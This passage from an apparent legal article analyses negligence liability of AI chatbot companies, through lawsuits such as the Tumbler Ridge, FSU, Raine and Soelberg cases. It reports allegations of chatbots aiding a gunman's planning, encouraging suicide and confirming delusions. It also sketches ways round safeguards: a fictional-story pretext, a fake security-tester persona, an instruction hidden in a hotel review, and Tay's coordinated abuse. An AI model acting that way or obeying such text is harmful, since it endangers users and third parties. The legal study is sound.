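In *Indian Towing v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground, allegedly because the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark. The US Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a lighthouse, but once it did and led sailors to rely on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep it working. The same principle can apply to private companies. A company that takes on the task of protecting someone may be liable for doing it carelessly if its carelessness increases the danger or if someone is hurt because of reliance on the company's protection.

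A secret filter is poor evidence of an undertaking to the public, and a published promise is better. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* states that the company notifies law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others." A plaintiff could argue that, by saying this, the company has undertaken to spot such conversations.

The victim would then have to show that she relied on the company or that it increased the danger to her. Most victims of violence have never read an AI company's safety policy, so few can say that they relied on it. A review that ends in a poor decision also does not normally leave them in more danger than no review at all. The company can therefore argue that even a careless review left them no worse off. This argument is weaker if an employee has written to the victim personally, or if the company's intervention has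 provoked the user.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then shot six people dead at a school and killed herself. In a letter to Canada's AI minister that month, OpenAI wrote that its automated system had detected her account and that the company had banned it in June 2025 after human review. The company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for telling the police.

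The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the messages referred to gun violence and that employees had discussed alerting the Canadian police. Owen and Hayes (2026) report in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that the system had flagged her conversations several times and that the company's leadership decided against a referral. After the ban, she opened a second account.

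The victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families are suing OpenAI in California, where it has its headquarters, alleging that it was negligent not to report the shooter to the police. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims in total against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the new suits on OpenAI's withdrawal from mediation, as Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reported on September 3. The province then brought its own suit over the failure to notify authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

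By September 18, OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the California suits. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI argues British Columbia is the better place for the trial, because the witnesses and records are there and the case concerns the province's police, schools and gun laws. An American court can dismiss a suit for that reason without deciding whether the defendant owed anyone a duty or whether the allegations amount to negligence. As of that date, no court had found that OpenAI owed these victims a duty or that it had been careless.

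If a court reaches the question, the admitted facts will not fit neatly under any exception. *Tarasoff* requires a special relationship and, after *Thompson*, an identifiable victim. The ban complicates a claim for negligent entrustment, since OpenAI stopped supplying the account it knew about. The families would need to show that OpenAI should have recognised her when she came back, and that the second account contributed to the attack. OpenAI did undertake a review, but the people at the school did not know about it and could not have relied on it. Factual cause is also a problem, because the ban came more than seven months before the shooting. The families must persuade a jury that the police, given a report in June, would have done something that prevented an attack in February.

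Canadian law might be somewhat more favorable to the plaintiffs. In *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts of a private party owed no duty to a woman whom a drunk guest injured on the road. But the court distinguished private hosts from businesses, which may take on implied responsibilities to the public as part of their trade. OpenAI is a business, and it already decides when to call the police about its customers. If it succeeds in having the trial held in Canada, it may find it harder to argue that it owed no duty.

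### The Florida State University shooting

The central allegation in the Florida State University case is that ChatGPT helped with the April 2025 attack in which a gunman killed two people and wounded six on campus. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the accused, Phoenix Ikner, on the place and time with the most potential victims and on which gun and ammunition to use. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* adds that, according to the authorities, ChatGPT told him an attack can attract more media attention if children are involved. These are accusations, and OpenAI denies wrongdoing.

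Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the FSU shooting, sued OpenAI in May 2026. Her claims include negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. Cross (2026) reported in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit that August. In September, OpenAI moved to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn. The court had not ruled on duty by then. Joshi has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

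The argument that OpenAI "could not have known" depends on what it means for a company to know something. Courts traditionally attribute to a company what its employees and agents know. On that view, if no employee read the conversation, OpenAI didn't know about it, even though its computers processed every word. Attributing everything a model processes to the company would go too far, since the company would then "know" the contents of every diary and draft novel users pasted in. A court could avoid both results by asking whether a reasonable company would have had a system that brought this conversation to an employee's attention. That is largely a question about design, so it leads back to the general duty.

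If ChatGPT told the gunman when the campus would be busiest and which ammunition to use, the widow can argue that OpenAI's own product increased the danger. That may help her, because she would not need an exception for failing to warn, and OpenAI's argument about warnings would not defeat her main claim. OpenAI's argument matters more to the negligent entrustment claim, which requires proof that OpenAI knew or should have known about this particular user.

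### *Doe v. OpenAI*

The most detailed allegations that a company knew a user was dangerous come from *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint that Edelson PC filed for a woman in San Francisco on April 9. Doe alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe after months of talking to ChatGPT that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. She says he also used it to write dozens of psychological reports about her, with scores, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

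On August 28, 2025, OpenAI deactivated a user's account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons," and it rejected his appeal the same day. The next day it restored the account and apologised. He then emailed its safety team a link to one of the reports, which gave Doe's full name. On November 13 Doe wrote to the company, called him her stalker and asked it to ban him permanently. A support employee replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling," and she heard nothing more. Over the following weeks he threatened her in voicemails and sent her family a menacing message that he had encoded with ChatGPT. Police arrested him in January 2026 on charges that included communicating bomb threats. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility, but in April a procedural failure by the state led to an order for his release.

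Doe did not have his chat logs when she sued and reconstructed events from what he had sent her, so some of the warning signs may look different in the full logs. Her lawyers present the title of one conversation, "Fetal suffocation calculation," as evidence of violent planning. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the title referred to the man's theory that a mother's sleep apnea harms her unborn child.

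In the *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), Doe asked for an emergency order that would block the man's access and require OpenAI to make sure he had not opened new accounts. On April 13 Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep his account suspended until a hearing on May 6 and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on April 8, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary, and the judge did not find that OpenAI owed Doe a duty or that her version of events was true.

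If Doe can prove what she alleges, negligent entrustment fits her case well. Like the mother in *Delana*, she told the supplier exactly who was dangerous and why, and it went on supplying him. She also has a better argument about an undertaking than the Tumbler Ridge families do, because an employee told her that OpenAI was reviewing her report, and she may be able to show that she held off from doing something else as a result. Restoring the account may only have returned the danger to its level before the ban. But Doe alleges that the apology convinced the man he had been right. If so, the botched ban left her in more danger than no ban would have.

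In *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (The Volokh Conspiracy), Volokh doubts that most of the plaintiff's claims will succeed, because she appears to have suffered severe distress but no physical injury. He suggests that she might do better with a negligent defamation claim, which does not require physical injury, but her complaint does not include one. If the man had carried out his threats, the same evidence of notice would have supported a much stronger case.

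### The arithmetic of false alarms

Companies have a serious objection to any duty to find and report dangerous users. Very few people plan violence, so even an accurate detector will mostly flag people who do not. Suppose a service has 100 million users, and 100 of them are planning serious violence. Its detector catches 99 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags one innocent user in a thousand. Employees then read every flagged conversation, clear 99 percent of the innocent users, and report 90 percent of the dangerous ones to the police. The police would still receive reports on about 1,000 innocent users and 89 dangerous ones.

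| Group | Planning violence | Innocent | Share planning violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| Users the detector flags | 99 | about 100,000 | 0.1% |
| Users the employees report | 89 | about 1,000 | 8% |

At ten minutes per conversation, the employees would need about 16,700 hours, or a month's work for roughly 100 people. A large company could manage that, but a start-up with twelve staff could not. The thousand innocent people are a greater concern. Some will be novelists, and others will be in a mental health crisis, when a visit from armed police can be dangerous.

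These numbers are a good reason not to make companies report everyone whom a filter flags, but they don't justify ignoring a letter from a victim. Suppose 10,000 users have each been the subject of a detailed complaint from a named person, and 200 of them are dangerous. The same detector would flag 198 of the dangerous users and about 10 of the others, so 95 percent of its alarms would be correct. Real results would be less clear-cut, because people in bitter break-ups write angry things and some complaints are malicious. Still, a complaint like Doe's raises the odds of real danger enough that a company should at least have someone read the account's recent history. It can also suspend the account for a week, which would harm an innocent user far less than a police visit.

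### When to call the police

OpenAI has lowered its threshold for referring users to the police. At the time of the Tumbler Ridge review, it looked for credible and imminent planning. Its current criteria allow for the possibility that a user may not discuss the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI vice-president Ann O'Leary told the Canadian government that under the new protocols the company would refer Van Rootselaar's messages to the police if it discovered them today, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

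The timing of the change could matter in court. Federal rules of evidence generally bar a plaintiff from proving negligence with precautions the defendant took after the injury. But O'Leary wrote in the same letter that the company had taken steps to improve its criteria "several months ago," Global News reported. That would be before the shooting, so the rule might not exclude evidence of the change, and the families could ask why nobody had applied the new criteria to accounts the company had already banned. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, later said OpenAI would review old cases this way. The company did not specifically confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

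A lower threshold also means reporting more innocent people. Suppose employees at the invented service become more willing to report, and now report 96 percent of the dangerous users they review but also 3 percent of the innocent ones. The police would hear about six more dangerous people and about 2,000 more innocent ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the police do with the reports, which no AI company controls.

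### Privacy and the incentive not to look

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), the Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues that companies should be more open about how they handle these cases, instead of reporting more of them to the police. One worry is that people will stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them. Justice Clark similarly feared in his *Tarasoff* dissent that patients would avoid treatment or hold back from their therapists, and that violence would increase as a result. The majority thought this speculative and held that confidentiality must give way when someone's life is in danger.

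The privacy objection is strongest against requiring companies to read more conversations. It is weaker once an employee has read one, because the company must then decide whether to act on what it knows. Canada's federal privacy statute already permits, but does not require, a company to disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet policy clinic, points out that restricting access to chatbots would also leave open what companies must do when their systems detect alarming behaviour.

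Suspending a user's access can also be unfair to the user. The man whose access Judge Kahn suspended was not a party to Doe's case, and nobody appeared for him. Companies can reduce this unfairness by giving users a real appeal, although Doe's allegations show that an appeal can also go wrong.

The remaining objection is that a duty based on knowledge gives companies a reason not to find out which users are dangerous. OpenAI could defend the Tumbler Ridge cases more easily if nobody at the company had ever looked at the account. A competitor might conclude that it should switch off its filters and dismiss its reviewers.

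The general duty removes some of this incentive, because a jury can find that a reasonable company would have been looking. But in a state that rejects the general duty or reads it narrowly, a company could still be better off not knowing. Federal law requires an online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service to report it to a national clearing house. The law does not require providers to search for it, but it limits their liability for making the reports. A similar law for threats of violence could protect companies that review and report in good faith, so that a careful company would face less legal risk than one that never looked. It would need a more careful definition of what to report, because an illegal image is usually recognisable on its own, whereas a sentence about a gun may come from a killer, a hunter or a crime writer.

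## When the manipulator's act relieves the company

A company can breach its duty of care and still avoid liability because of what the manipulator did. Its lawyers may argue that the manipulator would have caused the same harm without the chatbot. They may also accept that the chatbot contributed but argue that the manipulator's choice was a superseding cause, a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. If both arguments fail, the manipulator's share of the blame may still reduce the damages the company pays.

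### What a refusal would have changed

Factual cause depends on what would have happened if the company had taken the precaution it neglected. Suppose that in pattern B a reasonable deployer would have stopped the conversation once the man posing as a consultant asked for a way into a particular building. He might then have given up, invented a better lie, used another company's chatbot or searched the web for a floor plan. His former partner must show that stopping the conversation would more likely than not have prevented the assault.

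That standard of proof makes the result all or nothing. Suppose better safeguards would have prevented 40 of 100 assaults like this one. If nothing distinguishes the cases, each woman can show only a 40 percent chance that the company's carelessness made a difference, so all 100 lose. If better safeguards would have prevented 60, all 100 win. Details about the particular man therefore matter a great deal. If he had found the same plan on a website that afternoon, the company will probably win. If two rival chatbots had already refused him, the woman can argue that he had run out of easy alternatives, though the company can argue that he was clearly not going to stop.

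People who could look elsewhere do not always do so, although the argument that "he could have got it elsewhere" grows stronger as capable models spread. Some of the best evidence comes from suicide research. Richard Seiden (1978) followed up 515 people who had been restrained from suicide attempts at the Golden Gate Bridge and found that about 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. The figure does not apply directly to chatbots, because a refusal is a much weaker intervention than physical restraint, but it undermines the assumption that a determined person always finds another way.

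Encouragement is also harder to replace than information, which a user can often find with a search engine. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot in 2021 that he meant to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied that this was "very wise" and assured him he could do it. According to Krook, the sentencing judge found that this encouragement was part of the reason Chail committed his crime.

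An expert can rerun a chatbot conversation with a better filter in place, a kind of test that most accident cases don't allow. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, notes that such simulations may help prove causation, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. Because a model can answer the same message differently each time, the expert would need many runs and could report only how often the filter worked. The company may also have retired the model by the trial.

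The taskforce thinks an English court could draw inferences in the injured person's favour if the company failed to keep the chat logs. The California Supreme Court went further in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), after a father and son drowned unseen in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. A court could apply the same reasoning to a deployer that carelessly kept no records.

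English law has another possible answer to the problem of the 40 percent. In *Fairchild v. Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims by workers who had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos. Scientists could not show which exposure was responsible, so the workers only had to prove that each employer had materially increased the risk. As A&O Shearman note, courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury. Applying it to a man's decision to commit a crime would be a large step, because the uncertainty there concerns human choice and exists in many ordinary cases.

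### The risk that made the conduct careless

Section 29 of the third Restatement limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless, and section 34 applies the same limit when someone else's independent act also helped cause the harm. A later crime therefore does not end the company's liability by itself. If the company was careless because someone might do what the manipulator did, the manipulator's act cannot relieve it of liability.

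Courts used to be more willing to excuse a negligent defendant when someone else caused the harm deliberately. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railroad had spilled gasoline and a man struck a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad would be liable if he had done so carelessly but not if he had meant to start a fire. In *Britton v. Wooten* (1991), a grocer's staff had piled rubbish against a building's wall, creating a danger of fire whoever lit it. The same court let the building's owner sue the grocer, even though an arsonist might have started the fire.

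California's model jury instruction on criminal acts as superseding causes, CACI No. 433, requires a defendant company to prove that it did not know, and could not reasonably have foreseen, that someone would be likely to exploit the situation to commit "this type of act."

Two California decisions will probably frame the argument between OpenAI and the families. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a radio station offered a prize to the first listener to catch up with a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers raced after him, and one forced another car off the road, killing its driver. The California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the danger of reckless driving was what made it careless to run the contest.

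In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime hit a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her family argued that Apple should have made the app lock itself at driving speeds. The California Court of Appeal upheld the dismissal, holding that Apple owed no duty and that its design was not a proximate cause of the crash.

*Modisette* is a strong precedent for a deployer whose chatbot only answered a question. But a chatbot writes half of its conversation with the user, while Apple took no part in the driver's video call. If the chatbot also urged the user on, the deployer looks much more like the radio station.

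Some misuse will remain outside the scope of liability even under the Restatement. Arguing against strict liability, Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it. The example also illustrates a limit on negligence, because offering good programming lessons is not careless just because a pupil may use them to steal. The answer would change if the pupil had told the model whose wallet it was and the model had then written the program to break into it.

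### Describing the harm

A lawyer can make almost any event look unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail, and this can affect who wins. In the Scottish case *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even if an explosion was not. In the English case *Doughty v. Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten chemicals, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. He lost because the Court of Appeal held that the eruption was a different kind of accident from a splash, which his employer could have foreseen.

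In both cases, the lawyers could have described the harm broadly, as the injured men would prefer ("burns from something hot"), or narrowly, as the defendants would ("an explosion nobody expected"). The two sides in a chatbot case can also choose how broadly to describe the harm.

| Pattern | How the company might describe the event | How the injured person might describe it |
|---|---|---|
| A, the sham novelist | A man invents a novel and extracts one method over forty messages | A user at risk gets help to harm himself |
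| B, the sham consultant | A man poses as a security tester to get a plan for one building | A violent user gets help to reach his victim |
| C, the hotel review | A thief hides an instruction in a review of a hotel | An outsider uses text the system reads to steal from its user |
| D, the forum's bot | A forum spends an afternoon getting a bot to post one address | A group provokes a public bot into abusing someone |

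The broad descriptions are usually better because companies choose safeguards at about that level. They don't design filters specifically for hotel reviews. But a description can also be too broad. "A user comes to harm" would cover someone tripping over a laptop cable, and section 29 would then exclude nothing. A sensible test is whether the precaution the company neglected was meant to prevent events like this one.

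### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the sham novelist

Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that when Adam worried his parents would blame themselves, ChatGPT told him he did not owe them survival (Ayanian, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*).

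ChatGPT repeatedly urged Adam to seek help. His parents say he got past its safeguards by saying his questions were research for a story, which makes the case resemble pattern A. But they also allege that ChatGPT gave him the idea by telling him it could discuss the subject for "writing or world-building." If they prove this, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that the pretence was an independent act it could not have expected.

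In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI argued that the boy's misuse of the platform had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). OpenAI also said that he had thought about suicide for years before using ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use. Those terms barred under-18s from using the service without a parent's consent and barred all users from seeking help to harm themselves or bypassing safeguards. These arguments concern different elements of the case.

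His earlier suicidal thoughts matter mainly to factual cause. They make it more plausible that he would have died anyway, but they do not settle the question, because someone already at risk may also be the most affected by a few months of encouragement. Ayanian expects causation to decide the negligence claims in this and similar suits, and expects the results to depend heavily on the facts of each case.

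The misuse itself is a weak candidate for a superseding cause, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse such requests and a false story is one of the simplest ways around a refusal. OpenAI's rule against bypassing safeguards counts slightly against the company, because it shows that the company expected people to try.

The terms could matter more as a contract, but a minor can generally cancel a contract under California law. An adult such as the sham novelist would have a harder time escaping the terms, although California courts will not enforce a term that excuses gross negligence. The terms do not protect the company against claims by people who never accepted them, such as the victim in pattern B.

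OpenAI's best argument may be the traditional rule that suicide is a superseding cause. Courts have made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person who died or had caused a mental illness that left that person unable to resist the impulse. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court added an exception for defendants who meant to cause serious distress that then contributed substantially to a suicide. The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to allege intentional misconduct, but a company can deliberately relax its safeguards without meaning to distress anyone.

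The Restatement has no separate rule for suicide. Under section 34, a jury would ask whether suicide was among the risks that made the chatbot's design careless, and in *Raine* it plainly would be. If a court kept the old rule in full, a company could never be liable for a user's suicide, however badly it had neglected its safeguards against self-harm. That would be hard to reconcile with the reason for having those safeguards.

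Comparative fault is a more moderate defence. A jury would judge Adam by the care expected of someone of his age and experience, and might hesitate to assign him much blame. Some courts do not allow the defence where the defendant's job was to protect people from themselves. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), the New Jersey Supreme Court would not let hospital staff blame a suicidal patient for injuring herself. OpenAI never undertook to care for Adam as a hospital would, so a judge could distinguish *Cowan*. The adult in pattern A, who lied persistently, would probably lose a larger share of his damages.

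Ramakrishnan describes a contrasting case in which the user tells the truth. A lawyer tells a model that he is researching AI liability, works through hypothetical cases with it, and then uses what he has learned to kill himself. Ramakrishnan doubts that any court would hold the developer strictly liable. An honest researcher and someone posing as one may send identical messages, so whether the company was negligent depends on how it should respond to everyone who sends them, most of whom are probably telling the truth.

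### The Soelberg cases

Two lawsuits concern the same killing. On August 5, 2025, in Greenwich, Connecticut, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that the chatbot reinforced his belief that his family and friends were watching him and trying to kill him. They blame its tendency to agree with users and a memory feature that carried his delusions from one conversation to the next.

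First County Bank, which represents the mother's estate, sued in state court in San Francisco. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court there on December 29, 2025, in *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*.

Unlike the sham consultant, Soelberg apparently believed what he typed. His alleged delusion made his crime easier to foresee, because a man who believes his mother is trying to kill him may attack her. If a jury accepts that it was careless to let a chatbot confirm such beliefs, part of the reason will obviously be the danger to the people those beliefs concern. The sham consultant's victim will find foreseeability harder to prove, because the company will say the consultant's messages looked like ordinary professional work.

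OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss *Lyons* or pause it until the state case finished. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. His order did not address whether OpenAI was liable, but he observed that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that these may differ between harm to others and self-harm.

This distinction could produce an odd result. Suppose OpenAI knew that its model sometimes worsened users' suicidal thoughts but had heard of no attacks on other people. If the court describes the two risks separately, Soelberg's estate could win and his mother's could lose, even though she did nothing wrong and the same conversations led to both deaths. A court could avoid this by describing the risk as violence by a user whose delusions the chatbot had confirmed. That description would be fair if the evidence shows that OpenAI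 knew about the delusions, but generous to the mother's estate if the company knew only about suicidal thoughts.

If the mother's estate wins, the jury may still have to divide responsibility between OpenAI and her son. States disagree about whether a careless defendant can owe less because a criminal shares the fault. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), a California jury attributed 75 percent of the fault for an assault outside a bar to the attacker, 20 percent to the bar and 5 percent to the victim. The appeals court let the bar use this division to reduce what it owed. In California, a defendant may have to pay all the economic losses but pays only its own percentage of damages for pain and suffering.

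Say the woman in pattern B has $300,000 in medical bills and lost wages and $1 million in damages for pain and suffering, and the jury puts the company's share of fault at 20 percent. The company could owe the full $300,000 plus 20 percent of the $1 million, for a total of $500,000. The Florida Supreme Court took the opposite view in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), where a gunman had shot a man in a shop's car park. It held that the negligent businesses could not reduce their liability by assigning part of the fault to the gunman. Under that rule, the company would owe the full $1.3 million. Florida's legislature has since changed the rule for owners and operators of property, but that exception does not clearly cover chatbots.

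### *St. Clair v. xAI*

The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York in January 2026, alleging that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of her without her consent. She says that some were based on a photograph of her as a child and that Grok kept producing images after she complained. xAI moved the case to federal court and sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of use required her to bring any claim there.

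The users acted deliberately, but by St. Clair's account most of them did not have to trick Grok. They asked for the images and Grok made them. It would be strange to call a request a superseding cause of the image requested. A company might have a better argument if a user had got an innocent image from its system and altered it with other software. If St. Clair proves that xAI ignored her complaints, she will also have strong evidence that it foresaw the later images. Her main difficulties are the limits on claims for emotional harm and the question of whether xAI's terms bind her.

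### Planted instructions and Microsoft's Tay

In pattern C, the stranger's theft is a crime, but the risk of such theft is also why an assistant that holds card details should be kept from obeying text on web pages. In a similar English case, *Stansbie v. Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief took jewellery. The Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because theft was the very thing he should have guarded against. His contract with the householder also suggests how the hotel customer might avoid the rule on economic loss. The customer was not careless in asking for a comparison of hotels, so the company has little basis for claiming comparative fault.

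The forum in pattern D has a famous predecessor in the users who attacked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot released on March 23, 2016. Tay talked to the public on Twitter and learned from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abusive messages, partly by telling it to repeat what they wrote. Tay was soon posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The company apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this specific attack.

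In 2016, a deployer might have respectably argued that it could not foresee "this specific attack". A later deployer cannot plausibly claim surprise that strangers organised to corrupt a public bot, that the bot repeated their abuse, or that the damage took only hours. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, and xAI explained that faulty instructions had made it mirror users' posts, including extremist ones. A company that lets a bot repeat what crowds tell it should also expect the bot to publish home addresses. The deployer in pattern D could point out that Tay became notorious for slurs instead, but online mobs published people's addresses long before chatbots existed.

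Tay is evidence of what later deployers should have anticipated, but it does not prove that any one of them was careless. A company that blocked repeated text, kept personal addresses out of posts and had someone ready to switch the bot off might have acted reasonably even if it lost control of the bot for an hour.

### Should sophistication matter?

One possible compromise would relieve a company of liability only if the manipulator used a sophisticated jailbreak. Similarly, after a burglary, we ordinarily blame a householder who left the key under the mat, but not one whose lock only an expert could pick.

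The difficulty of an attack is hard to measure. Conversation length is a poor guide, because safeguards can weaken in a long conversation without any skill on the user's part. Technical difficulty depends on whether we mean inventing the method or using it. An expert may spend weeks devising a jailbreak that a teenager can then copy from a website, or a second AI system may generate it automatically. The most useful measure is probably the time skilled testers need to defeat the safeguards using only what was public at the time of the attack. Independent testers could measure this in advance. Otherwise, a jury will hear from opposing experts who already know the method and may find it hard to judge how obvious it was.

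Even a good measure of an attack's sophistication would add little. If no reasonable safeguard would have stopped the attack, the company already wins, because it was not careless or because its carelessness made no difference. A special rule for sophisticated attacks would change the result only where the company lacked a reasonable safeguard that would have stopped the attack, so it would protect companies that neglected a precaution they should have taken.

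The manipulator's sophistication is better treated as evidence that helps a jury decide which precautions were reasonable, and it can justify assigning more of the blame to the manipulator. Legislators can also punish manipulators directly. Krook proposes making it a crime to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails, which would deter some people without reducing a company's reasons to take care.

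### The English statement and California's AB 316

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes a view more favourable to companies. In a non-binding statement on AI liability under the law of England and Wales, published on July 7, 2026, it concludes that a person who develops or deploys AI is unlikely to be liable for a bad actor's misuse. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, there are exceptions where the AI was "obviously dangerous" or where the person had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the system's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for an exception to apply.

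The taskforce compares the developer of a general-purpose system to a knife manufacturer, who knows that some customers will commit violent crimes. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more serious and widespread damage. A deployer also differs from a knife manufacturer or gun maker because it keeps control of the chatbot after releasing it. The exception for people who could have prevented the misuse may therefore cover many hosted chatbots, and the outcome would depend on when the deployer "should have" acted.

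The taskforce takes a stricter view where nobody misused the system. It thinks a developer or deployer would very probably be liable for harm an AI causes while acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. This gives a company a reason to blame a human whenever it can. Pattern C is hard to classify as either misuse or autonomous action, because a criminal wrote the instruction but the assistant carried it out without any request from its user. The taskforce also notes that in England an injured person's own fault can reduce damages but never eliminate them.

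California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. OpenAI could not answer the Raines by saying that ChatGPT acted on its own, but it may still argue that Adam misused it.

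The forbidden argument can be hard to distinguish from the permitted ones. Suppose a company's expert testifies that no engineer could have predicted the model's reply to a particular prompt. The company will present this as evidence about foreseeability, and the injured person will object that it is really the autonomy defence. A judge could admit the testimony to show what the company could have anticipated, but not to suggest that responsibility passed to the software. A jury might struggle to separate the two purposes.

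### The coordinated California cases

Judge Murphy's coordination order (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026) covers twelve suits, including *Raine* and *First County Bank*. OpenAI supported coordination, while the Raines and the bank opposed it. The order paused the cases and barred further challenges to the complaints until a coordination trial judge took over. This helps explain why a suit filed in August 2025 had not produced an early ruling on causation.

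In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article described the question of whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as still central to the litigation.

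Mathias Habib's case, one of the new ones, leaves much less room for a misuse defence than *Raine*. Habib, a fifteen-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. His family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and introduced dark existential ideas without prompting. If that is accurate, he did not have to pretend to be writing a story. Even if Judge Schulman decides duty for all 33 cases together, he cannot do the same for causation, because Adam Raine, Stein-Erik Soelberg and Habib used ChatGPT in different ways.

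## How courts decide which precautions are reasonable

Negligence law requires only the precautions a reasonable company would have taken. A deployer accused of breaching its duty of care could almost always have done more, such as adding another filter, hiring more reviewers or refusing more questions, and it could have prevented every injury by closing the service. Both sides therefore need a way to tell which precautions it should have taken.

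### The Learned Hand test

On January 4, 1944, a barge called the *Anna C* broke away from a pier in New York Harbor, hit a tanker, sprang a leak and sank with its cargo of flour. The men who had checked its mooring lines were at fault. But the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier and had no honest excuse. If he had been aboard, he would have found the leak, and nearby tugs could have pumped out the water and kept the barge afloat. A federal appeals court had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too.

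In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Judge Learned Hand (1947) said that a barge owner's duty to take precautions depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the injury if it does (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no figures into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and he left open whether this was also required at night.

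Hand counted the burden on the barge's attendant, who lived aboard and "must go ashore at times," as well as the owner's expenses. A chatbot's safeguards similarly burden people other than the company, mainly users whose legitimate questions a filter wrongly refuses, and their loss belongs in the burden, B. Section 3 of the third Restatement lists the same considerations of likelihood, severity and burden, but does not put them in a formula.

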